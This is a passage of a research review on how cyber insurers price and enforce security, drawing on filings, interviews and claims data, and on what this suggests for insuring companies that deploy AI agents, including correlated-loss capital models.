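Insurers can also influence companies without measuring their security precisely. They can refuse to cover an agent that lacks particular protections against prompt injection. This requirement works like the required security level in Shetty's model. They can also base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry. A premium that rose with the number of refunds the agent handled would give the retailer no reason to make each refund safer, but would discourage it from using the agent where the benefit was small. Trout considers this deterrent worthwhile where competition leads companies to deploy AI too widely.

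Trout states that his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, did not fund the research. His framework is qualitative, with no estimates of how large the distortions are or how much of each an insurer could correct. Readers can therefore use it to identify promising markets, but not to predict whether a particular policy would reduce harm.

Trout applies the framework to the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Ordinary deployers fit his criteria less well because many would buy small policies, much of their risk comes from criminals, and their most frequent failures hurt themselves or their own customers, so market pressure already encourages care. A deployer fits better if its agents could do far more damage than it could pay for, as with a small developer whose agents have access to many clients' systems.

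## Interviews and price filings on how cyber insurers work

In most of the models, insurance improves security only if the insurer can tell how secure a customer is and sets its price or terms accordingly. To check whether cyber insurers do this, researchers have read the price formulas that American insurers file with state regulators and interviewed people who sell, buy and manage the policies.

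### Building a premium

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 sets of documents that insurers filed in New York, Pennsylvania and California between 2007 and 2017. It found 69 distinct price formulas. Nineteen set a flat rate, four of them with a rough adjustment for hazard. Another 11 used standard factors such as industry and past claims, but not security. The other 39 also used answers to security questions.

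*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides by the same team, includes an example of the simplest kind of pricing formula. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20 percent and its cost at $49,800, which gives an expected loss of $99.60. It reserved 35 percent of the premium for profit and charged every customer $153, so a small business would not have paid less by improving its security.

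In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator where their numbers came from. Some used published surveys, while others copied competitors, relied on their underwriters' judgment or borrowed figures from other kinds of insurance. One took its loss trend from ten years of claims against people who manage money on behalf of others, because it expected cyber claims to develop similarly. Another reported no claims in three years. Insurance professionals told Romanosky and colleagues that copying competitors is normal and appropriate. An insurer that copies a price learns nothing about which customers are safer, though copying may be a sensible way to enter a market.

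Woods extracted 26 price schedules from filings in California, and one of them shows how the more elaborate formulas work. The insurer starts with a base rate that depends on revenue, then multiplies it by factors for the deductible, the limit and the industry. A retailer with revenue of $50 million has a base rate of $5,225. It chooses a $25,000 deductible (a factor of 0.95) and a $1 million limit (a factor of 1), and retail is in hazard class 2 (also a factor of 1). Its yearly premium is

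$5,225 × 0.95 × 1 × 1 = $4,964.

This schedule has no factor for security. In another part of Woods's sample, one company asks ten security questions and adjusts its price by about 5 percent for each answer. The last row of the table applies that adjustment to the same retailer.

| Change | New premium | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $10–20 million | $2,473 | −$2,491 |
| Industry in hazard class 4 | $9,456 | +$4,492 |
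| Limit of $3 million | $6,180 | +$1,216 |
| Deductible of $100,000 | $4,285 | −$679 |
| One better answer about security | $4,716 | −$248 |

A $248 saving would pay for a cheap precaution, such as restricting one of an agent's credentials, if the insurer asked about it, but not for much else. Woods found that a company had to answer all ten questions satisfactorily to get the full 25 percent discount, which would be $1,241 for this retailer.

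A small discount may accurately reflect what a control saves the insurer. If claims took 53 percent of premiums, as they did across the American cyber market in 2025, the insurer would expect to pay this retailer about $2,600 a year in claims. A control that prevented a tenth of those claims would save the insurer about $260, so a discount of $248 would be close to fair. The premium is too small for a discount to pay for much security. For the riskier retailer in the earlier examples, which had a 20 percent chance of losing $5 million, the same $1 million limit would cost at least $200,000, so a 5 percent discount would be worth at least $10,000.

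Woods and Moore add in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* that a policy covers only part of the cost of an incident. The customer therefore gains more than the insurer from a good control, and a rational customer would already have bought it. They compare discounts for existing controls to student discounts on cinema tickets, which don't persuade anyone to go to university.

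Some formulas do give security more weight, but not always for measures that stop attacks. In one California filing, an insurer asks whether a company has an information security policy and whether it reviews that policy every year. The insurer multiplies the premium by 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers are yes, and by 1.10 to 1.20 if both are no. On a $4,964 premium, the midpoints of those ranges differ by about $1,490 a year. The retailer could save that much by writing a policy and reviewing it every year, without changing what its agent can do.

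The underwriter's judgment and the state of the market can matter more than any single answer an applicant gives. Many of the adjustments in Woods's sample let the underwriter choose a factor, often between 0.75 and 1.25. One insurer cut its price for a $50 million retailer by more than 40 percent after nine years. The filings leave out cover sold in the "nonadmitted" market, where insurers are exempt from some state rules, and they don't record which applicants an insurer turned away.

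Consumer policies show even less reward for security. For *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, Jain, Hrle and Woods studied 50 home and cyber policies sold in the United States and Britain. They found no sign of discounts for antivirus software or for multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

### What insurers ask their customers

Insurers mostly learn about a company's security from a questionnaire. Romanosky and colleagues found 34 distinct ones, with a median of 26 questions and a maximum of almost 70. Together they covered 118 topics, 51 on policies and procedures and only 21 on technology. The questionnaires tended to ask whether a policy existed rather than what it required. Only one asked how much the company spent on security.

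Such questions can miss the main weakness of an AI agent. The retailer could truthfully answer that it limits access to customer records because it limits what its employees can see, even if its agent can read the whole database.

Woods studied the British market through 11 insurers at Lloyd's, all of which he reached through one insurance broker. All 11 supplied their application forms, nine gave hour-long interviews, and nine completed a survey about their methods. The forms contained 1,043 questions, about three-quarters of them closed, such as yes-or-no questions. Underwriters rated access control as important but asked relatively few questions about it, which matters for agents with excessive permissions.

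| Method of assessment | Insurers that regularly use it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Application form | 8 |
| Telephone interview with the IT team | 7 |
| Outside intelligence about the company | 4 |
| Automated assessment tools | 3 |
| Telephone interview with the board | 2 |
| On-site audit | 1 |

Calls let underwriters follow up on odd answers and get a sense of a company's "security culture", which several valued. One said calls were often a waste of time because the person on the line didn't know the answers. Large companies that need several insurers may present to all of them at once, and some insurers then never receive a completed form. Without the form, it is harder for an insurer to compare customers or to learn later which answers predicted claims.

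Competition discourages insurers from checking applicants' security closely. One underwriter told Woods that colleagues avoided hard questions because they were "desperate to get the revenue in". Another said that brokers, who find cover on a company's behalf, choose whichever option takes the least effort. Woods and Moore describe a "race to the bottom" in which brokers steer applicants to the insurers with the easiest application. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain little by negotiating a lower price in return for stricter security obligations.

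The payment card industry avoided this race because the card companies jointly wrote a security standard for shops, and a shop that rejects it can't take card payments. Woods and Moore think that insurers who agreed on a standard this way would probably break competition law. Even the card standard has a weakness, since investigators have found after nearly every large theft of card data that the victim was not complying with it.

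### What insurers get their customers to do

Woods and Moore tested five assertions about how insurers improve security, using nine interviews with Lloyd's underwriters and earlier studies, including 15 interviews in Sweden and an analysis of 70 claims. The Lloyd's interviews are apparently the same nine that Woods reports, so the two works aren't independent evidence.

Woods and Moore found that insurers do assess security, but often superficially. Discounts for good security are small, and one underwriter said that good logging would not earn even 10 percent. Policies rarely oblige customers to maintain particular controls. In a well-known exception, the insurer Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System, which had allegedly left software unpatched and used factory settings after saying otherwise in its application. Insurers had also learned less from claims than one might expect,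 because they recorded them inconsistently. Woods and Moore think insurers have been most successful at helping customers after an incident. An insurer that pays for lawyers and technical experts can see its costs fall, but it can't easily observe an attack that a control prevented.

Talesh's 2025 book, *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, reports much larger fieldwork. Between 2016 and 2022 he attended eight industry conferences, bought access to a database of more than 90,000 cyber events, and interviewed 70 people, including underwriters, brokers, lawyers and forensic experts. He calls insurers "symbolic regulators", meaning that their services make customers look responsible without making them much safer.

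His best evidence concerns the services that insurers offer before anything goes wrong, such as staff training, vulnerability scans, incident response plans and a few hours with a consultant. These services are optional, and more than one interviewee said that fewer than 10 percent of customers used them. Even if a scan is free, the company still has to fix the weaknesses it finds.

Insurers and brokers also scan applicants' systems from the outside. Talesh found these scans unreliable, and some brokers did not pass the details on to the customer. Most brokers agreed to represent companies without requiring them to fix anything first. Large customers got personal attention, but some brokers relied on data and scans instead for smaller ones. The scans also can't show what a company's AI agent has permission to do.

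The British researchers MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, which drew on a literature review, interviews and workshops and was funded by the National Cyber Security Centre. Interviewees from government, industry and business consistently told them that the security benefits of cyber insurance had "yet to fully materialise". Most insurers had used neither financial rewards nor security obligations to change how customers behaved, although some of the more mature ones were moving in that direction. The researchers recommended that insurers agree on minimum controls for small and medium-sized companies, and require specific ones, such as regular backups and prompt patching, before covering ransomware.

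Interviews are good evidence of what insurers ask for and why they don't ask for more, but they can't show how secure insured companies would have been without insurance. Woods points out that companies that buy cyber insurance differ from those that don't, since a company has to manage its risks fairly well before it thinks of transferring them. Insurers could therefore get credit for precautions their customers were already taking. They could also get too little credit if companies fix their worst problems before applying because they expect to be refused otherwise.

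The interviewees also have interests of their own. Woods notes that underwriters can't reasonably be expected to question whether they assess risk well, since they earn a living by doing it. The 10 percent figure comes from what a few people in the trade remember or believe rather than from insurers' records.

Several of the interviews that Talesh quotes may describe a more lenient market than today's, because they took place in 2019, just as ransomware claims were starting to rise sharply. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many premiums, and an insurer that can raise prices that far can probably also demand more security.

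### Lawyers and incident findings

When a company with cyber insurance discovers a breach, it often calls a lawyer before a technician. The insurer supplies a "breach coach", a lawyer who directs the response and works with the forensic investigators. Talesh's interviewees liked this, partly because the coach assured them that later communications about the breach would be privileged. Legal privilege lets a client withhold certain communications with its lawyers from an opponent in court.

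Privilege can protect a company from a lawsuit while making it harder to prevent the next breach. Suppose the retailer's agent leaks customer records, and investigators find that an engineer had removed an approval step to save time. A written report saying so would help customers prove negligence. The lawyer may want the investigators to leave the finding out of the report, or to share it only with the lawyer. The retailer's engineers may then not learn what to fix, and the insurer can't record that the approval step was missing.

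Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that insurers don't know which controls work, in part because lawyers the insurers themselves supply sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, disagrees with them on much else but concedes this point, describing cases in which such lawyers stopped forensic firms from sharing findings even with the policyholder.

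Neither work reports how often this happens. A company might also investigate more frankly if it knows its opponents will not see the results, so abolishing privilege could produce fewer findings instead of more useful ones. Trout proposes reducing the benefit of hiding findings by legally requiring companies to report incidents and imposing strict liability for catastrophic harm. Fault would still matter in ordinary agent failures, so the lawyer's incentive would remain in those cases.

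### Schwarcz and Wolff's case against relying on insurers

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. According to Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), many people then expected insurers to do better than regulators, because insurers would learn from claims which controls worked, reward customers who used them and update their requirements every year. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this didn't happen and that AI insurance will probably fail in the same way.

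Cyber insurers are short of data. For years, American companies had to report breaches of personal information but could keep most other incidents secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so even good records went out of date. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

Without good data, an insurer can't tell which controls deserve a discount. It also can't easily check whether a customer has them. A company may use multi-factor authentication but leave it off some old accounts, and a questionnaire will show only that the company uses it. A thorough technical inspection would find the gap, but it costs money and annoys the customer, who can go to a rival with a shorter form. The insurer therefore bases its prices on revenue and industry, which are easy to check.

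These problems reinforce one another. An insurer that inspects little can't link its claims to particular security controls, and lawyers may keep the details it lacks out of the incident file. Without that link, the insurer can't show that its inspections prevent losses, so it has a harder time persuading the next customer to accept one. It can still make a profit, because revenue and industry predict losses well enough across thousands of customers, but each customer learns that better security barely changes its premium.

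The filings support most of this argument. Schwarcz and Wolff say that most insurers price by revenue and industry instead of security practices, but 39 of the 69 formulas that Romanosky and colleagues found included security questions. The effect of one more control on the price was usually small or left to the underwriter, so the practical conclusion is much the same.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder for insurers for several reasons. Companies can hide many AI failures, and sometimes nobody can tell whether AI played a part. If an attacker uses AI to find a weakness and write the malicious software, the victim may see only an ordinary break-in. Few insurers employ people who can examine AI systems, and experts agree less about how to protect them than about how to protect ordinary computers. AI losses also fall under several kinds of policy, so no single team at an insurer sees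 enough of them to become expert.

An IBM survey shows how hard it is to learn which controls work. It found that 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97 percent of those had no access controls for their AI systems. The 97 percent figure is evidence for access controls only if the other companies were more likely to have them. An insurer could make this comparison, because it has application forms from customers who were breached and from those who weren't. Romanosky (2022) recommended merging application and claims data for this purpose, and said that insurers still didn't know which controls reduced risk most.

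Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may be able to handle some AI risks. Crashes of self-driving cars are visible and could become frequent enough to model well statistically. Accidental AI failures also involve no opponent who adapts, although Schwarcz and Wolff expect rapid technical change to cancel much of that advantage. Refund errors by the retailer's agent might be fairly easy to insure, since they are frequent and show up in the accounts. A prompt injection that makes the agent quietly copy customer records is much closer to the cases that worry them.

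They conclude that governments should require companies to report AI harms and to test and audit their systems. They admit that regulators face many of the same difficulties as insurers. But a regulator can make reporting compulsory for everyone, whereas a customer who dislikes an insurer's questions can leave. Better reports would also help insurers.

### Trout's reply

Trout thinks Schwarcz and Wolff underrate how much cyber insurers have learned. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on an annual form, and some get information from the large cloud companies that host those systems. They also now agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that watches computers for signs of an attack. An insurer can make these controls a condition of cover without calculating what each one is worth.

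Some underwriters told Woods that they used security information to decide whether to offer cover, not to set the price. A price filing would not show this, which answers part of the criticism. If the retailer can't get a policy until it limits its agent's refunds, setting that limit may be worth far more to the retailer than a $248 discount.

But a condition works only if someone checks it. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers sometimes require multi-factor authentication but struggle to make sure customers install and maintain it properly. An insurer can refuse to pay after discovering a false answer, as Columbia Casualty did, but by then the harm has happened. If insurers did this often, companies would also trust their policies less. AI agents could be easier to check in some respects, because an insurer could directly inspect a setting such as a refund limit.

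Policy conditions also have no effect where no insurer offers cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers are excluding AI risk instead of setting standards for it.

Trout also argues that a premium tied to the scale of a company's AI use can restrain the company even if the premium doesn't reflect its precautions. He points out that cyber insurers remain profitable while relying on rough measures such as company size and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that such measures may keep insurers solvent, but they disagree with Trout about whether premiums can do some good without reflecting precautions.

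In Woods's schedule, the premium depends on a company's revenue, not its use of AI, so a retailer that lets an agent take over all its refunds would still pay $4,964. The premium also reflects a company's activity only weakly, since a company with $75 million in revenue pays only twice as much as one with $15 million. A premium based on the number of refunds would track the agent's use more closely, and the insurer could check that number against the retailer's accounts.

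The charge would also have to be large enough to matter. If the agent saves the retailer $100,000 a year in wages, even doubling a $4,964 premium would not make the retailer reconsider. The premium would matter more to a deployer whose agents could cause losses in the millions, if insurers recognized the risk and charged for it.

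## Claims data on whether insured organizations became safer

Interviews and price filings show what cyber insurers ask of their customers, but claims data are needed to show whether those customers then had fewer or smaller losses. The most revealing period began in 2019, when ransomware claims started to rise. The losses eventually led insurers to raise prices and turn away applicants on a scale unprecedented in the cyber market.

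### The ransomware surge

Most of the American figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators collect insurers' accounts. According to its *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021), the 20 largest cyber insurers had an average loss ratio of 44.6 percent in 2019 and 66.9 percent in 2020. Three of the 20 spent more on claims in 2020 than they earned in premiums. Attackers had begun threatening to publish the data they stole, which gave even victims with good backups a reason to pay a ransom.

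Insurers first raised prices. Brokers reported increases of 10 to 30 percent in the last quarter of 2020. Increases averaged more than 25 percent in every quarter of 2021, according to AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* on that year. Insurers also raised deductibles and, in some industries, cut policy limits from $10 million to $5 million. The number of policies fell by 6.8 percent in 2021, after growing by 21 percent in 2020.

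Insurers then began to require particular controls. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* lists 12 that its insurance broker, Marsh, told clients to adopt, including multi-factor authentication and tested backups. A backup that attackers can't reach lets a company restore its files without paying a ransom. Companies that lacked any of the 12 controls risked being refused cover, and some companies found it nearly impossible to buy. Allianz, for example, refused to insure an airport partly because the airport had weak backups and no multi-factor authentication for remote access, according to an Allianz employee writing in Pain and Romanosky's report.

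Many companies say they spent money to meet such demands. Pain and Romanosky cite a 2024 survey by Sophos in which 76 percent of companies had increased their security spending to apply for cyber insurance. In a survey by Delinea, about 96 percent had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. Sophos and Delinea both sell security products, and neither survey shows that the purchases prevented attacks. The surveys are still the most direct evidence that insurers changed what companies did, because respondents gave insurance as the reason. But in the same years some regulators began to require multi-factor authentication and some large software vendors switched it on by default, so many companies would have adopted it anyway.

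### Why loss ratios fell

Cyber insurers' loss ratios fell sharply in 2022. AIG's fell from 131.8 to 47.8 percent on policies that cover only cyber risk, according to Fitch figures in Carrier Management (2023). A fall like this would be expected if customers had become much safer, but higher prices would also produce it.

Premiums and policy numbers help to distinguish between the two explanations. The table takes both from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025). The loss ratios come from NAIC for 2019 and 2020, from the broker Aon for 2021 and 2022, as reported by Mukhopadhyay (2023), and from AM Best for 2024, as reported by Reinsurance News. The last column is the premium per policy multiplied by the loss ratio.

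| Year | Premiums | Policies | Premium per policy | Loss ratio | Claims cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | 3.31 million | $683 | 45% | about $300 |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | 4.02 million | $685 | 67% | about $460 |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | 3.75 million | $1,288 | 67% | about $860 |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | 3.91 million | $1,856 | 45% | about $840 |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | 4.37 million | $1,621 | 49% | about $790 |

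The average premium rose by 44 percent in 2022. If claims had cost as much per policy as in 2021, that increase would have lowered the loss ratio from 67 to about 46 percent. The actual ratio was 45 percent, so higher prices can explain nearly all of the improvement.

The last column is only approximate. Insurers calculate loss ratios from the premiums they earn during a year, which lag behind the premiums they write when a market is growing, so the claims costs for 2020 to 2022 are probably too high. In addition, more than half of the policies are small additions to other insurance. Still, claims costs per policy probably did rise steeply until 2021 and then level off above their 2019 level.

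Better security may have helped stop the rise, but lower coverage limits may have too. If a company with a $100,000 deductible has an $8 million loss, the insurer pays $7.9 million under a $10 million limit and $5 million under a $5 million limit. The lower limit reduces the insurer's cost by 37 percent, although the company is no safer. Insurers also turned away some applicants, and if these were the riskiest, the remaining customers would have looked safer without changing anything. AM Best's *Best's Market Segment Report* on 2022 credits higher prices, tighter underwriting and a decrease in ransomware attacks. Fewer attacks would have reduced claims at companies with good and bad security alike.

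NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) concludes that insurers' tougher terms improved their customers' security. That is plausible, but the report does not compare these customers with companies that did not face those terms. The number of claims rose by almost 40 percent in 2024, while the number of policies stayed the same. This does not prove that security got worse, because insurers closed nearly three claims without payment for every one they paid, and customers may have been reporting more incidents.

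Comparing insurers with one another should remove some of these problems, since they faced much the same attackers in the same years. If some insurers were better at choosing customers or making them safer, their loss ratios should be low year after year. A few insurers had low ratios in both 2023 and 2024, including the Hartford (about 11 percent in both years) and Beazley (18 percent, then 9 percent). Other insurers' ratios changed a lot. Travelers' rose from 22 to 54 percent, and AIG's fell from 79 to 49 percent. At-Bay, one of the technology-led insurers known for combining cover with security services, had a loss ratio of 56 percent in 2024, somewhat worse than the market as a whole. An insurer can also have a low loss ratio because it charges more or sells to a safer industry, so even the Hartford's record doesn't show that it made its customers safer.

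### Which controls go with fewer claims

Marsh McLennan tried to find out which controls matter by matching clients' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. Its report, *Using cybersecurity analytics to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, draws on hundreds of completed questionnaires. For each control, the analysts divided the incident rate among companies without it by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

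| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings automatically | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on employees' computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on computers and servers | 2.23 | 82% |
| Aim to fix high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
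| Aim to fix critical flaws within seven days | 1.57 | 53% |

The top result, a ratio of 5.58, depends on very few companies, because only 4 percent lacked the control. If 500 companies had answered, 20 would have lacked it. Five incidents among those 20 would fit the reported ratio, and four would lower it to about 4.5.

Fixing high-severity flaws quickly appears to help more than fixing critical flaws quickly, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. A likely explanation is that only well-run security teams get to the less urgent flaws within a week, and these teams also prevent incidents in many other ways. Marsh McLennan tested each control without adjusting for the others, and warns that companies tend to have several at once. An insurer therefore can't use the ratios to estimate how much adding one control would reduce a company's risk.

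The results for multi-factor authentication were surprisingly weak. Requiring it for all remote logins had a ratio of 1.25. The ratio was 0.85 for requiring it for administrators and 0.84 for requiring it for the most sensitive data, so companies with those protections had slightly more incidents than companies without them. Companies that did all three had a ratio of 1.44, or about 31 percent fewer incidents. Marsh McLennan concludes that the control works only if a company uses it everywhere. Its head of cyber analytics, Scott Stransky, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies use it on some systems so that they can truthfully say they have it.

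That conclusion makes technical sense, since an attacker needs only one unprotected login. But in a sample this small, ratios of 0.84 and 1.44 could both be partly chance. The insurers' own requirements may also have distorted the comparison. A company that couldn't buy insurance because it lacked multi-factor authentication could not have filed a claim. Unless the analysts excluded such companies, they would have counted them as having no incidents, which would make the control look less useful than it is.

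A later study used far more data, covering thousands of organizations, according to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025). It found smaller differences, according to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. Companies whose multi-factor authentication could resist phishing were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than those with weaker versions. Each additional 25 percent of computers with endpoint detection, which watches for signs of an attack, was associated with a 10 percent lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, the likelihood would be about 34 percent lower with full coverage than with none, compared with the 55 percent implied by the earlier ratio of 2.23 for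 similar software.

These are still correlations. Rehearsing a response mainly helps after an attack has succeeded, so it probably would not prevent many breaches by itself, and Marsh suggests that planning leads companies to improve other controls. Marsh also earns money from selling insurance and security advice. Still, insurers now have some evidence for requirements they had based largely on expert opinion. In Marsh McLennan's first published results, automatic enforcement of secure settings ranked first, but it was not among most insurers' three preferred controls at the time.

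### Comparing insured and uninsured companies

Knowing exactly which controls work would not show that insurance made companies adopt them. A direct comparison of insured and uninsured companies would not show this either, because the two groups differ before anyone buys a policy.

In the earlier example, careful retailers have a 0.5 percent yearly chance of a loss and careless ones have a 1.5 percent chance. If insurers accept only the careful ones, uninsured retailers will have losses three times as often as insured ones, although insurance has changed nobody's behaviour. If instead only careless retailers want insurance, and insurers' requirements cut their risk to 1 percent, insured retailers will have losses twice as often as uninsured ones, even though insurance has prevented a third of their losses.

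In Pain and Romanosky's report, Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen describes a study of American companies from 2019 to 2022, based on data from one of the largest insurance brokers. Companies with past incidents or poor security scores from outside raters were more likely to buy cover. The study also used surveys to distinguish companies that wanted insurance from those that got it. Good answers about their own security helped companies get cover, while the outside scores made no clear difference and had little effect on premiums. Insurers mostly protected themselves by limiting how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

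The study's most important result is that it found no evidence that companies' risk increased after they bought insurance, whether measured by security scores or by incidents. This counts against the fear that insured companies stop trying to protect themselves, but it is not evidence that they became safer. Companies often applied for insurance after an incident or a fall in their security score, and many would have recovered without it. That recovery could have hidden some decline in how carefully they managed security. The study period also included the years when insurers were most demanding, so the result may not hold when insurance is easy to get.

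A better test would compare customers whose policies renew on different dates. If an insurer began requiring tested backups on 1 January, customers renewing that month would face the requirement almost a year before those renewing in December. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a difference in their losses during the year would probably be due to the requirement. The insurer would need to record incidents the same way for both groups and track customers who left rather than comply.

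Researchers could test insurers' scanning and alert services in the same way. Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' systems from the outside for weaknesses, also runs decoy computers to detect new attacks and warns customers about flaws that criminals are exploiting. By its own figures, 45 percent of ransomware claims in 2024 began with access through a virtual private network, which connects remote employees to a company's systems, and 18 percent through remote desktop software. An outside scan can often find both, so the alerts address a real cause of claims. Allianz describes warning policyholders in March 2024 about a flaw in Citrix software. Neither account includes the number of customers who fixed the problem because of a warning, or the number who would have fixed it anyway. In another survey that Pain and Romanosky cite, nearly a third of respondents did not know of any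 free security services in their policy.

### Insurance and ransom payments

Insurance could also make attacks more profitable. Li and Liao cite several studies that link insurance to more attacks because it covers ransoms and speeds up their payment. They also cite the legal scholars Parchomovsky and Siegelman, who call it "third-party moral hazard" when insurance changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract, such as an attacker.

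Insurance can make a company more or less willing to pay a ransom, depending on what the policy covers. Suppose an attacker locks a retailer's order system, and restoring it without the attacker's help would cost $800,000 in lost sales. Without insurance, the retailer might pay a ransom of up to $800,000. With a policy that covers ransoms but not lost sales, the retailer has a reason to accept even a $2 million demand. If the policy instead covers lost sales but not ransoms, the retailer has a reason to refuse any demand.

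Many policies cover both ransoms and lost sales, so an insurer would rather pay a $500,000 ransom than $800,000 for a retailer's lost sales. Paying the ransom saves the insurer money, but it finances attacks on other companies, most of which the insurer doesn't cover. If good backups reduce the lost sales to $100,000, the retailer and its insurer would both rather refuse the $500,000 demand. An insurer that requires backups can therefore reduce ransom payments even if its policies cover ransoms.

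Ransom payments seem to have become less common. NAIC's 2025 report cites Verizon's finding that 64 percent of victims refused to pay, a higher share than before. Aon's American clients paid 77 percent less on average in 2024 than in 2023, which Aon attributes to better controls and negotiation. However, a few very large payments can skew an average. If insurance were the main reason victims pay, payments would probably not have become rarer as the insurance market grew. But these figures don't separate insured from uninsured victims, so insured companies may still pay more often than they would without insurance.

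There is also little evidence that attackers need insured victims. Pain and Romanosky cite Verizon data in which ransomware appeared in 88 percent of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, more than double the rate at larger ones, although only around 10 percent of such businesses worldwide have cyber insurance. Small companies are easier to break into, so these figures don't rule out that some attackers look for insured victims and demand more from them.

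### Security requirements after prices fell

By the time of NAIC's 2025 report, cyber insurance prices worldwide had fallen 22 percent from their mid-2022 peak. US insurers cut prices for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026, according to AM Best figures in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). AM Best's Christopher Graham said insurers raised prices immediately during the ransomware surge, but this time they have kept cutting prices while loss ratios rise.

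Some of the financial pressure on customers has eased. NAIC reports that many companies used the softer market to seek higher limits and lower deductibles, so they may now bear less of their own losses. Lower prices also reduce the dollar value of any percentage discount for good security. A 5 percent discount on the $4,964 premium from Woods's price schedule was worth $248, but would be worth $194 after a 22 percent price cut.

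It is less clear whether insurers have relaxed their security requirements. The NAIC collects data on premiums and claims but not on the conditions insurers set. According to its 2025 report, companies kept investing in controls and underwriters looked favourably on this, which suggests that the main requirements survived. If insurers stopped asking about controls, a company that had already set up multi-factor authentication would gain little by removing it, but controls that need continual work, such as testing backups or fixing flaws within a week, could lapse more easily.

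Meanwhile, losses have shifted towards problems that the earlier requirements do less to prevent. AM Best reports that third-party claims are rising by about 30 percent. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that, in Chubb's claims data through December 2025, the average claim nearly doubled for large companies but stayed about the same for small and medium-sized ones. Chubb attributes the increase partly to lost business during outages and to lawsuits over data breaches and privacy. Good backups shorten outages but don't protect records that an attacker has already copied.

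### A similar path for AI agents

Insurers could probably get companies that deploy agents to adopt a few simple controls, as they did with multi-factor authentication. These could include a cap on the agent's payments, credentials that allow only the access a task requires, and backups that the agent can't delete. Most companies would find these controls cheaper than going without insurance, provided the insurer covers agent failures.

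Marsh McLennan's results suggest that partial adoption of a security control may bring little benefit. For example, a retailer might cap the refunds its customer-service agent can issue but let its purchasing agent send any amount to any supplier. To find such gaps, the insurer would need a list of all the company's agents and the accounts each one can use.

A bigger problem is how long the evidence takes to arrive. Ransomware claims began rising in 2019, and insurance prices rose sharply from late 2020, but Marsh McLennan didn't publish its first analysis of controls until 2023. By then its claims data were more than a year old. If evidence about agents takes as long, companies will have replaced the models involved several times. Insurers would do better to start with limits on what an agent can access than to wait for claims data on which model-level defences work, because access limits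 remain useful when the model changes.

Insurers may not have much power to insist on either. In 2021, a company that refused an insurer's demands had trouble finding another insurer. Prices have now fallen for two years, so such a company can probably find an insurer that demands less. Large losses from agents would change that, because insurers would again raise prices and turn applicants away. Until then, the companies most likely to meet strict requirements are those that would have secured their agents anyway.

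## Scenario models of many agents failing together

Insurers recovered from the ransomware surge because claims arrived over several years, which gave them time to raise prices and tighten terms. A flaw in a popular AI model could produce thousands of claims in a week. Whether insurers could cover those claims depends on how closely their customers' losses are linked, and on whether customers would pay for the capital insurers need to survive a very bad year.

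### Why more policies may not help

Suppose an insurer sells n policies, and each policy's yearly loss has a standard deviation of σ. The correlation between any two policies' losses, ρ, is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. To find the variance of the average loss (its standard deviation squared), one adds up n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², then divides by n². The result is

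σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

More policies shrink the second term towards zero but leave the first one unchanged.

If 10,000 companies each have a 2 percent chance per year of losing $1 million through their AI agents, each company's expected annual loss is $20,000, with a standard deviation of $140,000. If the losses are uncorrelated, the average loss per policy typically varies by about $1,400 from year to year. If the correlation between any two companies' losses is only 0.05, the average varies by about $31,000, and selling a million policies instead of 10,000 would reduce that variation by only about $30.

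A correlation of 0.05 could arise as follows. In 99 years out of 100, about 1.7 percent of the companies have a loss, each from a separate cause. In the remaining year, a shared failure occurs and 33 percent of the companies have a loss. The insurer pays about $169 million in an ordinary year and $3.3 billion in the year with the shared failure.

The insurer needs capital to survive the bad year. Suppose it must be able to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and investors want an extra 8 percent a year on capital they might lose. If losses are uncorrelated, the insurer needs about $36 million beyond its expected claims, which adds about $290 to each premium. If the shared failure is possible, it needs about $3.1 billion, which adds about $24,900. The premium before expenses rises from about $20,300 to $44,900, even though each company's own risk is unchanged.

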